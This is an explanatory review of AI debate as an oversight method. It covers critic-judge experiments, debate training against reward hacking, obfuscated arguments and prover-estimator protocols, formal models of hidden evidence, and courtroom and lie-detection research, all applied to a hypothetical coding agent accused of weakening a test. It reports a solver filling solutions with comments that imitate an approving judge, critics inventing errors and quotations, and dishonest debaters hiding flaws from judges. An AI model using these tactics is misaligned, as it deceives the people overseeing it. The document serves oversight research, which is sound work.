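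The second requirement is that the judge check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairings where debate helped on code and logic, judges usually did, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. The smallest Qwen judge showed a similar drop. When there was a critic, both judges tended to summarise its opinion as if it were testimony.

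Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate can help, and that the minimum depends on the task. The gpt-oss judge seems to have fallen below it on code but not on mathematics. The ability required can't simply be the ability to solve the problems, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited greatly from debate. The weak judges lacked the ability to check an argument, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they tried. Nobody has measured this minimum separately from whether debate helped, so a company can't yet use it to predict which judges will be good enough.

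The evidence also doesn't separate the effects of the two requirements, because in both pairings where debate failed on code, the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking. The models in those pairings were also among the less capable ones, which could explain the failures, and five pairings are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Even the better judges may have relied on the critic more than the reviewed verdicts suggest. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would account for some of the difference. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from judges approving whatever a more capable critic said. This is compatible with the high rates of checking, because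 those were measured only on correct verdicts.

If they are right, a judge who can't check the critic may still do well by believing it, provided the critic is accurate and has no reason to mislead. The manager who does not read code would be in this position with the watchdog, and whether to believe it would depend on why it makes its accusations.

### Why one message was enough

In the pairings where debate helped on code and logic, adding rebuttals to the critic's first message made no measurable difference. Verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. In the story experiments, judges also did about as well after one round as after three.

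The critic did the useful work before the exchange began, when it read the solution, decided whether it was correct and gave a reason, such as an input on which the program would fail. Neither side could change its position afterwards, so both mostly used their later speeches to defend what the judge had already seen. Elasky and colleagues recommend a procedure that uses less compute, in which one model answers, another criticises once and a third judges. They recommend this only for single verdicts, because rebuttals might still be useful in training.

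Adding a second advocate was no substitute for having someone examine the solution. On code, having two consultants each write and defend their own solution didn't significantly help the larger Qwen judge, and it made the smallest one worse.

One reader of the post objected that this is just a more elaborate way of grading answers, not adversarial debate. The researchers agree that the format isn't adversarial, and they chose it partly to make the comparison with consultancy fairer. The objection matters for accusations because these critics had no stake in the verdict. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions, and they seldom invented faults.

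### A critic that earns a reward for winning

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic a stake in the outcome. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. They trained a single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not train. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

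In the single-player baseline, the solver trained without a critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to fill its solutions with comments that imitated an approving judge or a critic who could find no flaw. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

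With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline. A solver that the researchers rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The gain is only about two percentage points, and the upper figure comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, since someone without known answers can't tell when to stop training. That is reasonable, but the comparison isn't perfectly even. They used a learning rate four times lower for debate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, which may have delayed some of the decline in accuracy.

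### How the reward encourages false accusation

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward, r, was the share that accepted it, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. In an invented example, a solution is correct, the critic says so, and seven of the eight verdicts accept it, so the critic receives 0.125. If the critic instead claims to have found an error and two of those seven verdicts change to rejections, it receives 0.375.

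Training compares several critiques of the same solution and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The false objection gets the highest reward even though most of the verdicts went against it. The critic's reward doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct, so conceding gets the lowest reward, and an unfounded objection gets a higher one whenever it changes a verdict or two. Over many solutions, the critic learns to object to nearly all of them.

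This is close to what happened. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also complained about supposed ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints occasionally earned part of the reward but seldom won a majority of verdicts.

The critic was usually called an "Honest Broker" and told to confirm correct solutions. In other runs, it was told to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The trained critics behaved the same way under both instructions because the reward was the same. A company that told its watchdog to be fair but rewarded it for upheld accusations could likewise expect the instruction to make no difference.

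False objections sometimes failed. In one published example, the solver found the two values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. The critic replied that the solver had contradicted itself when handling the case where the first term is zero. The judge redid the algebra, found both values correct and rejected the objection.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, the critic argued more boldly. It made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. The researchers also instructed solvers and critics to mislead. Training stopped the solver from giving wrong answers on purpose, since solving the problem was the easier way to win. But a critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge continued to invent errors.

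### Constraints on the critic

Kenton and colleagues think that a trained critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. In Wells and colleagues' mathematics debates, for example, the critics learned to condemn every solution. The main restraint on them was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on each critique, with a penalty for going over. The limit stopped the critics from winning by length alone, but they still objected to correct solutions. A short limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

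Two other conditions seem to have helped. The solver and the critic trained together, so the solver could adapt to the objections it faced. Early attempts with a fixed critic did no better than the single-player baseline, and neither did debates that allowed a draw. The judge could also check much of the mathematics. With a weaker judge, letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, even though the solver used the reply partly to accuse the critic in capital letters.

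Changing the reward might remove more of the incentive to raise false objections. Elasky and colleagues propose that when the critic agrees with the solver, neither is rewarded, and both are penalized if the solution turns out to be wrong. When they disagree, the winner is rewarded and the loser is penalized. If the reward for winning equals the penalty for losing, a critic that sees no fault does best to agree, unless it expects a false objection to succeed more than half the time. In the scheme that Kenton and colleagues used, even a small chance of success was enough to make a false objection worthwhile. Elasky and colleagues' proposal is untested, and it would not deter a critic that had learned to fool the judge most of the time.

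Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic according to the known answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when it was rewarded for its own classifications, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. The trained critic's objections to correct solutions therefore don't show that it couldn't recognise them as correct.

### Resolving the disagreement together

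If rewarding a winner causes these problems, one response is to remove the contest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, ask two models with different answers to find the truth together. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the dispute depends. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and writes a new argument. The models repeat this until they agree or run out of turns, and then the judge gives an answer.

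On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. The study covers disputes in which at least one model started with the correct answer, so the judges of the debates did about as well as if they had picked one of the two models' answers at random.

The mathematical argument by Jiang and colleagues shows where a gain like this can come from. Suppose the judge accepts any answer the two models agree on and can only guess when they still disagree. Let c be the share of disputes that end with both holding the correct answer, and w the share that end with both holding the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is then

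c + (1 − c − w)/2 = 1/2 + (c − w)/2.

Debaters who cannot change sides never agree, so a judge who guesses between their two answers is right half the time. Collaboration improves accuracy if the models persuade each other of the truth more often than of a mistake. For example, if they agree on the truth in 40% of cases and on a mistake in 15%, a judge who accepts their agreed answers and guesses in the other 45% is right 62.5% of the time.

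An accused agent that benefits from hiding the truth breaks this condition. Suppose the coding agent always denies that it weakened the test on purpose, while the watchdog is honest and sometimes finds the denial convincing. When the agent is guilty, the two can never agree on the truth, so c is zero and every agreement is a mistake. If the watchdog concedes in 40% of disputes, the manager is right in 30% of the cases where the agent is guilty and 70% of those where it is innocent. If guilty and innocent agents are equally common, the manager is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The procedure helps overall only if the watchdog concedes more often to innocent agents than to guilty ones, and the watchdog may be unable to tell them apart when the agent's reasoning is private.

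Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason reliably and follow their instructions, and they say their method is about as vulnerable as debate if one model is dishonest. It could be more vulnerable when the accused is guilty, because if the watchdog gives way, the manager doesn't hear its objection. Even a watchdog that keeps objecting may fail to convince the manager. In an informal study of debates over malicious code, Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes found that the dishonest side often won.

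Searching for a crux before a debate could still be useful. The watchdog and the agent might agree that the test was changed, so the manager would only have to judge intent.

### False accusations and missed faults

The manager can uphold a false accusation or miss a real fault. A single accuracy score combines these two mistakes, and the experiments by Elasky and colleagues show why it is better to count them separately.

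With the larger Qwen models on code, adding the critic's first message to the solution lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 35 percentage points and barely changed its rate for correct ones. With Claude Opus on the puzzles, the critic raised the judge's acceptance rate by 33 points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones. Without the critic, that judge had rejected too many solutions. Both changes improved macro-F1, but in a misconduct dispute the first would mean catching many more guilty agents, while the second would mean clearing many more innocent agents and a few more guilty ones. Which change is more valuable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on the base rate, the share of accusations that are true.

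Counting either mistake requires knowing the truth, which can be hard to establish even for code. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, they found problems in 57% of them. The most common problem was a description that could reasonably be read in more than one way. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, but its test rejected a series of the length needed to include both. Two debaters wrote code that fitted the description and the judge accepted it, but the faulty test marked the debaters and the judge wrong.

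The researchers could repair or drop such a task, but the company can't do the same with the instruction to update the tests where needed, because the agent has already acted on it and the dispute is about how the agent interpreted it.

The company could still measure the watchdog's reliability on the claim that the agent changed the test's limit. It could change some test files, leave others alone, and count how many changes the watchdog misses and how many it falsely reports. Known solutions allow the same check in the mathematics and programming experiments.

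Intent has no comparable answer key. The nearest substitute is to tell an agent to cheat, much as Kenton and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, and see whether the watchdog notices. Kenton and colleagues describe their version as a relatively mild test. Some of their solvers revealed that they were supposed to be wrong, and an agent that decided to cheat without being told might be more careful.

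## Formal models of disputes with private information

In the experiments described so far, both debaters had the same material, so the results do not show what happens when only the accused knows a crucial fact. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, asking what a decision maker should conclude when an interested party could have shown evidence but did not. The answer depends on what that party was able to prove. The theory of AI debate has mostly dealt with cases where both debaters have the same facts but the honest one cannot find the flaw in a long argument.

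### Evidence that a party can hide but not fake

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) worked out when all the relevant facts will come out if interested parties compete to influence a decision and can verify what they say. In models of this kind, a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose coding agents can prove how many of their last ten jobs passed an outside inspection. An agent with ten passes will show its record. The manager then knows that a silent agent has nine at most, so an agent with nine does better to show its record than to let the manager assume it has fewer. The same reasoning applies to agents with eight passes, then seven, and so on, until only agents with no passes have nothing to gain by showing their records. A manager who reasons this way learns every agent's record without a watchdog.

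The manager has to know that every agent has such a record and that agents want to look good. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker is this well informed and strategically sophisticated. Competition is generally not enough for a less informed or less sophisticated decision maker, because both parties may prefer to leave out the same fact. For example, if one company built both the watchdog and the coding agent, neither might mention a fault in how the company trains its models.

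Competition helps an unsophisticated decision maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Any mistaken conclusion then hurts one of the parties, who can correct it by showing the missing evidence, so the decision maker does not have to work out what silence means.

Whether an accuser and an accused have opposed interests depends on how the company rewards them. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early formal study of debate, debaters whose rewards are not zero-sum have reasons to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. A watchdog that gains nothing by exposing the agent might leave a false story unchallenged.

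### What silence implies

In the example of the ten inspections, every agent could prove its record. An innocent agent accused of weakening a test may be able only to deny it, and a guilty agent would deny it too. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) describes settings of this kind, including trials, in which what the parties gain depends on the decision and not on what they privately know. "Silence" below therefore includes a denial without evidence.

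Suppose 30% of accused agents are guilty and an innocent agent can prove its innocence 80% of the time. An innocent agent always shows its proof if it has one, and a guilty agent cannot fake one. Out of 100 accused agents, 30 are guilty and silent. Of the 70 innocent agents, 56 prove their innocence and 14 are silent because they lack the records to prove it. That makes 44 silent agents, of whom 30 are guilty, so silence raises the probability of guilt from 30% to about 68% (30/44).

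If g is the probability of guilt before anyone speaks and v is the share of innocent agents that can prove their innocence, the probability of guilt after silence is

g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − v)).

The next table keeps g at 30% and changes only v.

| Innocent agents that can prove it | Probability of guilt after silence | Innocent agents left silent, per 100 accused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70 |
| 50% | 46% | 35 |
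| 80% | 68% | 14 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

When nobody can prove innocence, silence is uninformative and the probability of guilt stays at 30%. As more innocent agents become able to prove it, fewer of them stay silent, but those who do look guiltier. When 95% of innocent agents can prove it (v = 95%), a silent agent is about 90% likely to be guilty. A manager who condemns agents at that probability would condemn every innocent agent without records, even though the manager's reasoning is correct.

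The larger danger is that the manager has the wrong value of v. Suppose the company keeps detailed logs for half of its jobs and none for the rest, and that innocent agents can prove their innocence 80% of the time with logs and never without them. A silent agent then has a 68% chance of being guilty if its job was logged and a 30% chance if it was not. A manager who does not know which jobs had logs can only use the average v of 40%, which gives 42% for both agents. The manager therefore overestimates the chance of guilt for the agent from the unlogged job and underestimates it for the other.

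The reason a record is missing also matters. If server failures destroy the logs of guilty and innocent agents equally often, a log lost this way is not evidence for or against guilt. If the agent could delete the logs itself, their absence is suspicious, because a guilty agent has more reason to delete them.

In the dispute over the weakened test, v is probably high for the claim that the agent changed the limit. An agent that had not changed the test could point to the file's history, so silence would be strong evidence against it. For the claim about intent, v may be close to zero, because an honest agent has no reliable way to prove that it misread an instruction. The manager should not treat silence about intent with the same suspicion as silence about the change.

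### What an accuser adds

In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995), several informed parties speak in turn to an uninformed decision maker, and each can prove only some of what it says. Lipman and Seppi look for rules of inference that lead to the full truth even if the decision maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the decision maker knows that the speakers' preferences over the decision conflict, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little for such rules to work.

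A party can correct a false claim without proving the whole truth. Suppose the agent says that it changed the limit before running any tests. The watchdog can refute this with one log entry that records a failed test from before the change. It has a reason to produce the entry, because a mistaken acquittal would count against it.

To correct a false claim, a watchdog must know that it is false and have evidence against it. The speakers in Lipman and Seppi's model are informed, like debaters who have read the same story. A watchdog that cannot see the agent's reasoning may want to correct a false account of that reasoning but be unable to.

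The earlier calculation can include the watchdog. Let u be the share of guilty agents whose guilt the watchdog can prove. If neither side produces proof, the probability of guilt is

g(1 − u) / (g(1 − u) + (1 − g)(1 − v)).

With u and v both at 80%, the probability of guilt is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The agent's silence suggests guilt and the watchdog's silence suggests innocence, so they cancel out. If the watchdog can still prove guilt 80% of the time but innocent agents can never prove innocence, the probability of guilt falls to about 8%, because a guilty agent would probably have been caught.

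When the dispute is about intent, u and v may both be zero. The probability of guilt then stays at 30%, and debate without new evidence should not change it. A manager who wrongly assumed that the watchdog could prove bad intent 80% of the time would instead lower it to 8%. So a manager who doesn't know what each side could have shown can wrongly condemn agents that lack records or wrongly clear agents whose accusers lack them.

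### Evidence that costs more to fake

In practice, parties can often fake evidence at some cost. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, studies legal penalties that depend on the evidence a party presents, where the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. As an invented example, suppose a satisfactory record costs an honest party 1 unit and a dishonest party 10, and the penalty for presenting no record is 5. The honest party will present a record, while the dishonest party will accept the penalty because producing a record would cost more.

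The system has separated the two without establishing what happened. Sanchirico concludes that finding the truth has no direct role in deterrence, and that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even when it is available. Deterrence depends on whether misbehaving leaves someone worse off than behaving well.

A coding agent's own notes do badly on this test because a language model can write an innocent-sounding explanation as easily as a true one. Logs on a separate system that the agent cannot edit do much better. Deterrence also requires a penalty that matters to the accused, and it is unclear whether any penalty a company could impose on a model would deter it as a fine deters a firm. The manager has to decide about a single incident, so besides deterring misconduct, they need to know what happened.

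### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always say which half of Alice's count was wrong. But sometimes an honest debater knows the conclusion is false and cannot find the false step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. In tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

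For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime because no number from two up to its square root divides it. Exactly one does. Bob runs a fast test that proves the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factor. Alice splits the range in two and says that neither half contains a factor. One half does, and Bob has to guess which. The debate continues on the half he picks, so if he guesses wrong even once, the remaining range contains no factor and he loses. His chance of guessing correctly through 20 splits is about one in a million.

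The judge could settle this example by running the same test as Bob, but other questions may have no test that the judge can follow. The judge also cannot simply reject any long argument that the opponent doubts, because honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might seriously limit how far debate can scale. UK AISI describes the imbalance as one of computation, in which the dishonest debater needs little computation to deceive, while the honest one may have to solve an intractable problem to win.

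It is often impossible to write out every step for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form an AI system can check, but too long for the system to produce in a form a human can check. Debate therefore has to follow one path through the argument, so a dishonest debater can hide an error in a part that the debate does not examine.

None of this requires private information. Alice and Bob both have the same number, and Bob could find the factor if he had enough computing power. A watchdog with the complete record of a change to thousands of lines of code could be in Bob's position. If the company never recorded the agent's reasoning, more computing power would not help the watchdog, because there would be no reasoning to search.

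Barnes and Christiano had a remedy for debaters who use an ambiguous word and decide what it meant only after hearing the reply. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, and that copy does not know what came later. A company that had saved the coding agent's state could try something similar by restoring a copy to the moment after the edit and asking it what "update the tests" had meant. The copy would not know about the watchdog's charge, so it could not tailor its answer to the charge. It could still lie if it had cheated on purpose and expected questions.

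### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial answer. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, not find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

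Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and Bob gives each one a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), so Bob can doubt the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong. To win, Alice must identify one of his estimates as too high or too low and show that she is right, which she may be unable to do if she doesn't know where the error is either.

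The protocol lets honest debaters win with computing resources comparable to their opponents', as long as the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is not stable, since raising each estimate from 99% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. If every step were true, Bob's slight caution would defeat a correct argument.

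Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover's false argument, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a true one. The effect of an unstable argument therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. It could condemn an innocent coding agent that must prove its innocence, or let a guilty one go free if the watchdog must prove guilt.

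One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and follow the majority. Five independent pieces that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. If all five repeat the same source, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* argues that a prover could supply related evidence that the judge has no way to distinguish from independent evidence. Its author doesn't work on debate and posted the argument to have specialists check it, so it deserves caution. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the protocol cannot verify independence.

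The weakness matters for accusations because one agent may have produced most of the evidence. The agent could write in a code comment, in a message describing the change and in its notes that it thought the edit was allowed. All three statements depend on the agent's honesty, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

The guarantee also assumes, in effect, that the debaters have the same access to the facts. It limits how much more computing power the honest side needs, and both sides can appeal to the same sources of judgment, but the watchdog still lacks access to any record that only the agent has. If the watchdog puts the probability of an honest misreading at 70% and the agent says this is too low, the debate must eventually reach a statement that the judge can check, and there may be no such statement about a private thought.

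### Judges who make systematic errors

Even when a debate reaches a checkable statement, the judge must still check it correctly. The 2019 formal study left open how gradually debate fails as a judge departs from the ideal. It also noted that debaters might bribe or threaten the judge, and that they would only need the judge to believe them, even if they couldn't follow through.

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debate is vulnerable when a judge's errors are systematic, because debaters can steer the argument towards points the judge consistently gets wrong. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of the statements that could come up. A dishonest debater can't count on the judge's errors if they are random. But if the judge always makes the same mistakes, the debater can try to steer every debate to one of the 5% that the judge gets wrong, so high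 average accuracy offers little protection.

This analysis assumes the debaters are evenly matched, and the problem remains even if both know everything relevant. Private information makes it worse because the honest debater may have no evidence to steer the judge back to a more reliable line of argument.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If seven jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each juror right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, the majority is right only 29% of the time, and adding jurors would make it wrong more often. The jurors therefore need different blind spots, which is hard to arrange when they are all copies of one model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that larger panels of copies did not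 produce significantly more accurate verdicts in experiments.

A diverse jury might correct one manager's tendency to trust confident technical explanations, but it cannot supply a missing record. If all the jurors believe that an innocent agent would have kept proof, they will all make the same mistake when an innocent agent has none.

Other remedies change the procedure around the judge. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats debate as a shortcut through a larger process of judgment that would be impractical to run in full. Designers can choose whether that process includes counterarguments, when it consults a person and how it trains its judges. The post presents this as a partial fix.

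### One party facing a fallible human

The manager may have no watchdog and have to question the agent alone. Zhang and colleagues analyse this case using a language model with a private state, such as its weights and retrieved documents, and a human who cannot see that state and sometimes makes mistakes. Their analysis has no second debater, so it does not assume that anyone else knows the model's private state.

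The human asks the model for details and checks them. The human accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. For example, if a conference schedule violates at least one of its 20 requirements, a person who checks one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a violation.

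Suppose each check would expose a false claim half the time and the human carries out every check correctly. A false claim then passes five checks about 3% of the time (1/32) and 20 checks about one time in a million. But more checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model answers adequately and the human checks correctly in 98% of rounds, the minimum chance of accepting a true claim is about 90% after five rounds and 67% after 20.

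Small checks may be easier for people, but they are not necessarily reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' own simulations, a second language model replaced the human and rejected most deliberately wrong answers in two stress tests. However, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

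The agent's private state is no obstacle if its claim has consequences that the manager can check. For example, if the agent claims that it changed no other safety limits, the manager could pick files at random and compare them with the originals. The manager has no comparable check, with a known chance of exposing a lie, for the claim "I thought the instruction allowed it." Zhang and colleagues do not count answers to requests for clarification as evidence, so under their rules this claim would be rejected by default however much the agent explained its reasoning, even if the agent were innocent.

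Recording more of what agents do would help, but the records may contain confidential information, such as customers' invoices. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters who follow the rules can disclose information they shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues describe conditions under which a reviewer who follows the protocol learns only that the claim is true. That could protect the invoices, but only for claims the manager already has a way to check.

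## Human experiments on adversarial fact-finding and lie detection

Courts often judge people who know more about an event than their accusers do, and they use two broad procedures to find out what happened. In an adversarial system, such as the one in the United States, each party collects and presents its own evidence while the judge and jury mostly listen. In an inquisitorial system, common in continental Europe, a neutral magistrate directs the investigation. Debate resembles the adversarial system. A manager who directed the inquiry into the weakened test, choosing which records to examine and questioning both AI systems, would act more like the magistrate.

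Economic theory doesn't settle whether adversarial or inquisitorial procedure is better. In Shin's model, from *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) weighs the parties' better information against the magistrate's neutrality and finds that neither system always does better. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experiments on the two systems, which compared how much relevant information each brought out and how accurate the decisions were.

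### A fact that only one side knows

One of those four closely resembles the dispute over the weakened test. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) studied disputes in which one party knew a fact that would damage its own case, and the other party either knew nothing about it or had hints. According to the usual summary, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the fact more often when the other party knew nothing, and the adversarial procedure did so when the other party had hints.

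Hints probably help an opponent because the opponent then knows what to ask about and has a reason to keep asking. It is less clear why a magistrate without hints would do better than an opponent without them. Perhaps people are more open with a neutral questioner, in which case the result may not carry over to AI systems.

If the logs record that the coding agent ran the old test, saw it fail by forty cents and then changed only the limit, the watchdog has a hint and can press the agent to explain that sequence. Without such a record, the watchdog has no more information about the agent's reasoning than the manager does, and there is little reason to expect its questions to be better than the manager's.

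### How advocates search for evidence

Supporters of adversarial systems often claim that partisan lawyers search harder for evidence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students, who acted as attorneys in an invented stabbing case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had quarrelled in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams acted in self-defence.

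The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case with points they were trying to save, and each additional fact required more points than the last. They chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half of them to advance one party's interests, with some of their pay depending on the verdict, and the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also varied whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

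Partisans searched harder than students working for the court only when the evidence was against them. When a quarter of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for the court's students. Otherwise there was no significant difference. Partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, while the court's students passed on roughly the mix of facts they had found.

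Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would receive from both attorneys. The table shows the share of facts favouring one side, first among the facts the attorneys found and then among those they presented.

| Found | Presented: both work for the court | Presented: only this side is partisan | Presented: both are partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
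| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Two partisans made an uneven case look more even. This is useful if the first evidence found is misleading, but if that evidence is accurate, the stronger side's case looks weaker to the judge than it is. Partisans also did not give the judge more facts, since each kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between them.

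If the watchdog reports neutrally while the coding agent defends itself, the manager is in the situation in the third column, where the evidence always tilts towards the partisan. Making the watchdog partisan too would remove the tilt when the evidence is balanced, but it would also bring back the incentive, seen in the mathematics experiments, to make false accusations.

Lind and colleagues tested only five to ten pairs of each type and did not measure whether judges reached correct verdicts. A more important limit for AI disputes is that both sides in the experiment could buy facts from the same stock, whereas a watchdog cannot find a record that nobody made.

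Taking a side can also change what people believe. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants read evidence in an assigned role and then gave their own verdicts, which leaned towards the assigned side. Spamann (2024) found a similar bias in law students' predictions after they had argued one side of a case, and reminding them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. An accuser's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that the accusation is true, at least when the accuser is a person. If models behave similarly, a watchdog model told to look for misconduct could be sincere and still biased.

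### Judging a denial by how it sounds

Without records of the agent's reasoning, the manager might try to tell from the denial itself whether the agent is lying. People are bad at judging other people's statements this way. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

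Given these figures, the manager should learn little from an impression of whether an agent is lying. Suppose 30% of accused agents are guilty, all of them deny the charge, and the manager is as good at detecting lies as the average judge. Out of 100 agents, the manager will think that 14 of the 30 guilty ones are lying, along with 27 of the 70 innocent ones. An agent that seems to be lying therefore has about a 34% chance of being guilty, and one that seems truthful has about a 27% chance, both close to the initial 30%.

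Judges could be more or less accurate with AI systems than with people. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment noticed most of GPT-4's lies because it argued badly for wrong answers, but judges may notice fewer of later models' lies.

*Adversarial Inquisitions* (Findley, 2012) cites research showing that rehearsal makes witnesses more persuasive, even when they are lying, and that observers judge prepared statements less accurately than unprepared ones. A language model can draft and revise its explanation many times before anyone reads it. Asking for an immediate answer may not help, because a model may be able to produce a polished one without much preparation.

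Competition between advisers may not be enough to help less skilled judges reach the level of skilled ones. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) had people solve problems after hearing from competing experts. The competing testimony alone did not close the gap between less skilled and skilled participants, but adding either a penalty for lying or a threat that someone would verify the statements did.

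Both additions work only if someone can discover the lie. A company can threaten to check an agent's account of the order of its test runs, and can restrict the agent if the account is false. It can't make a similar threat about the agent's account of what it was thinking, unless some other record could contradict that account.

### Equal skill and unequal knowledge

Michael and colleagues acknowledge serious criticisms of adversarial litigation. A more skilful lawyer can win a weaker case, and in American criminal trials the prosecution usually has more money and better access to evidence. Each side can keep much of its evidence secret and surprise the other at trial. Long trials are so expensive that many defendants accept a plea bargain, sometimes against their own interests.

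Findley argues that these inequalities undermine the main reason for an adversarial system, because competition exposes falsehoods only when the two sides are roughly equal. One study he cites found that court-appointed defence lawyers in New York had investigated only 27% of their homicide cases and 12% of their other felony cases. In the rest, the judge may have heard lawyers for both sides when only one side had investigated.

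Michael and colleagues reply in part by suggesting that both sides use identical models. They add that AI debates can be long without costing as much as a trial. They reject an inquisitorial system for AI because a neutral AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and creating that incentive is the problem they are trying to solve. That objection has less force when a human manager can direct the inquiry.

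Their reply works well for skill. It can also work for resources if the company gives both copies the same computing budget and files. Surprise evidence needs a separate rule, such as requiring both sides to disclose their evidence before the debate starts, because identical models can surprise each other as easily as different ones can.

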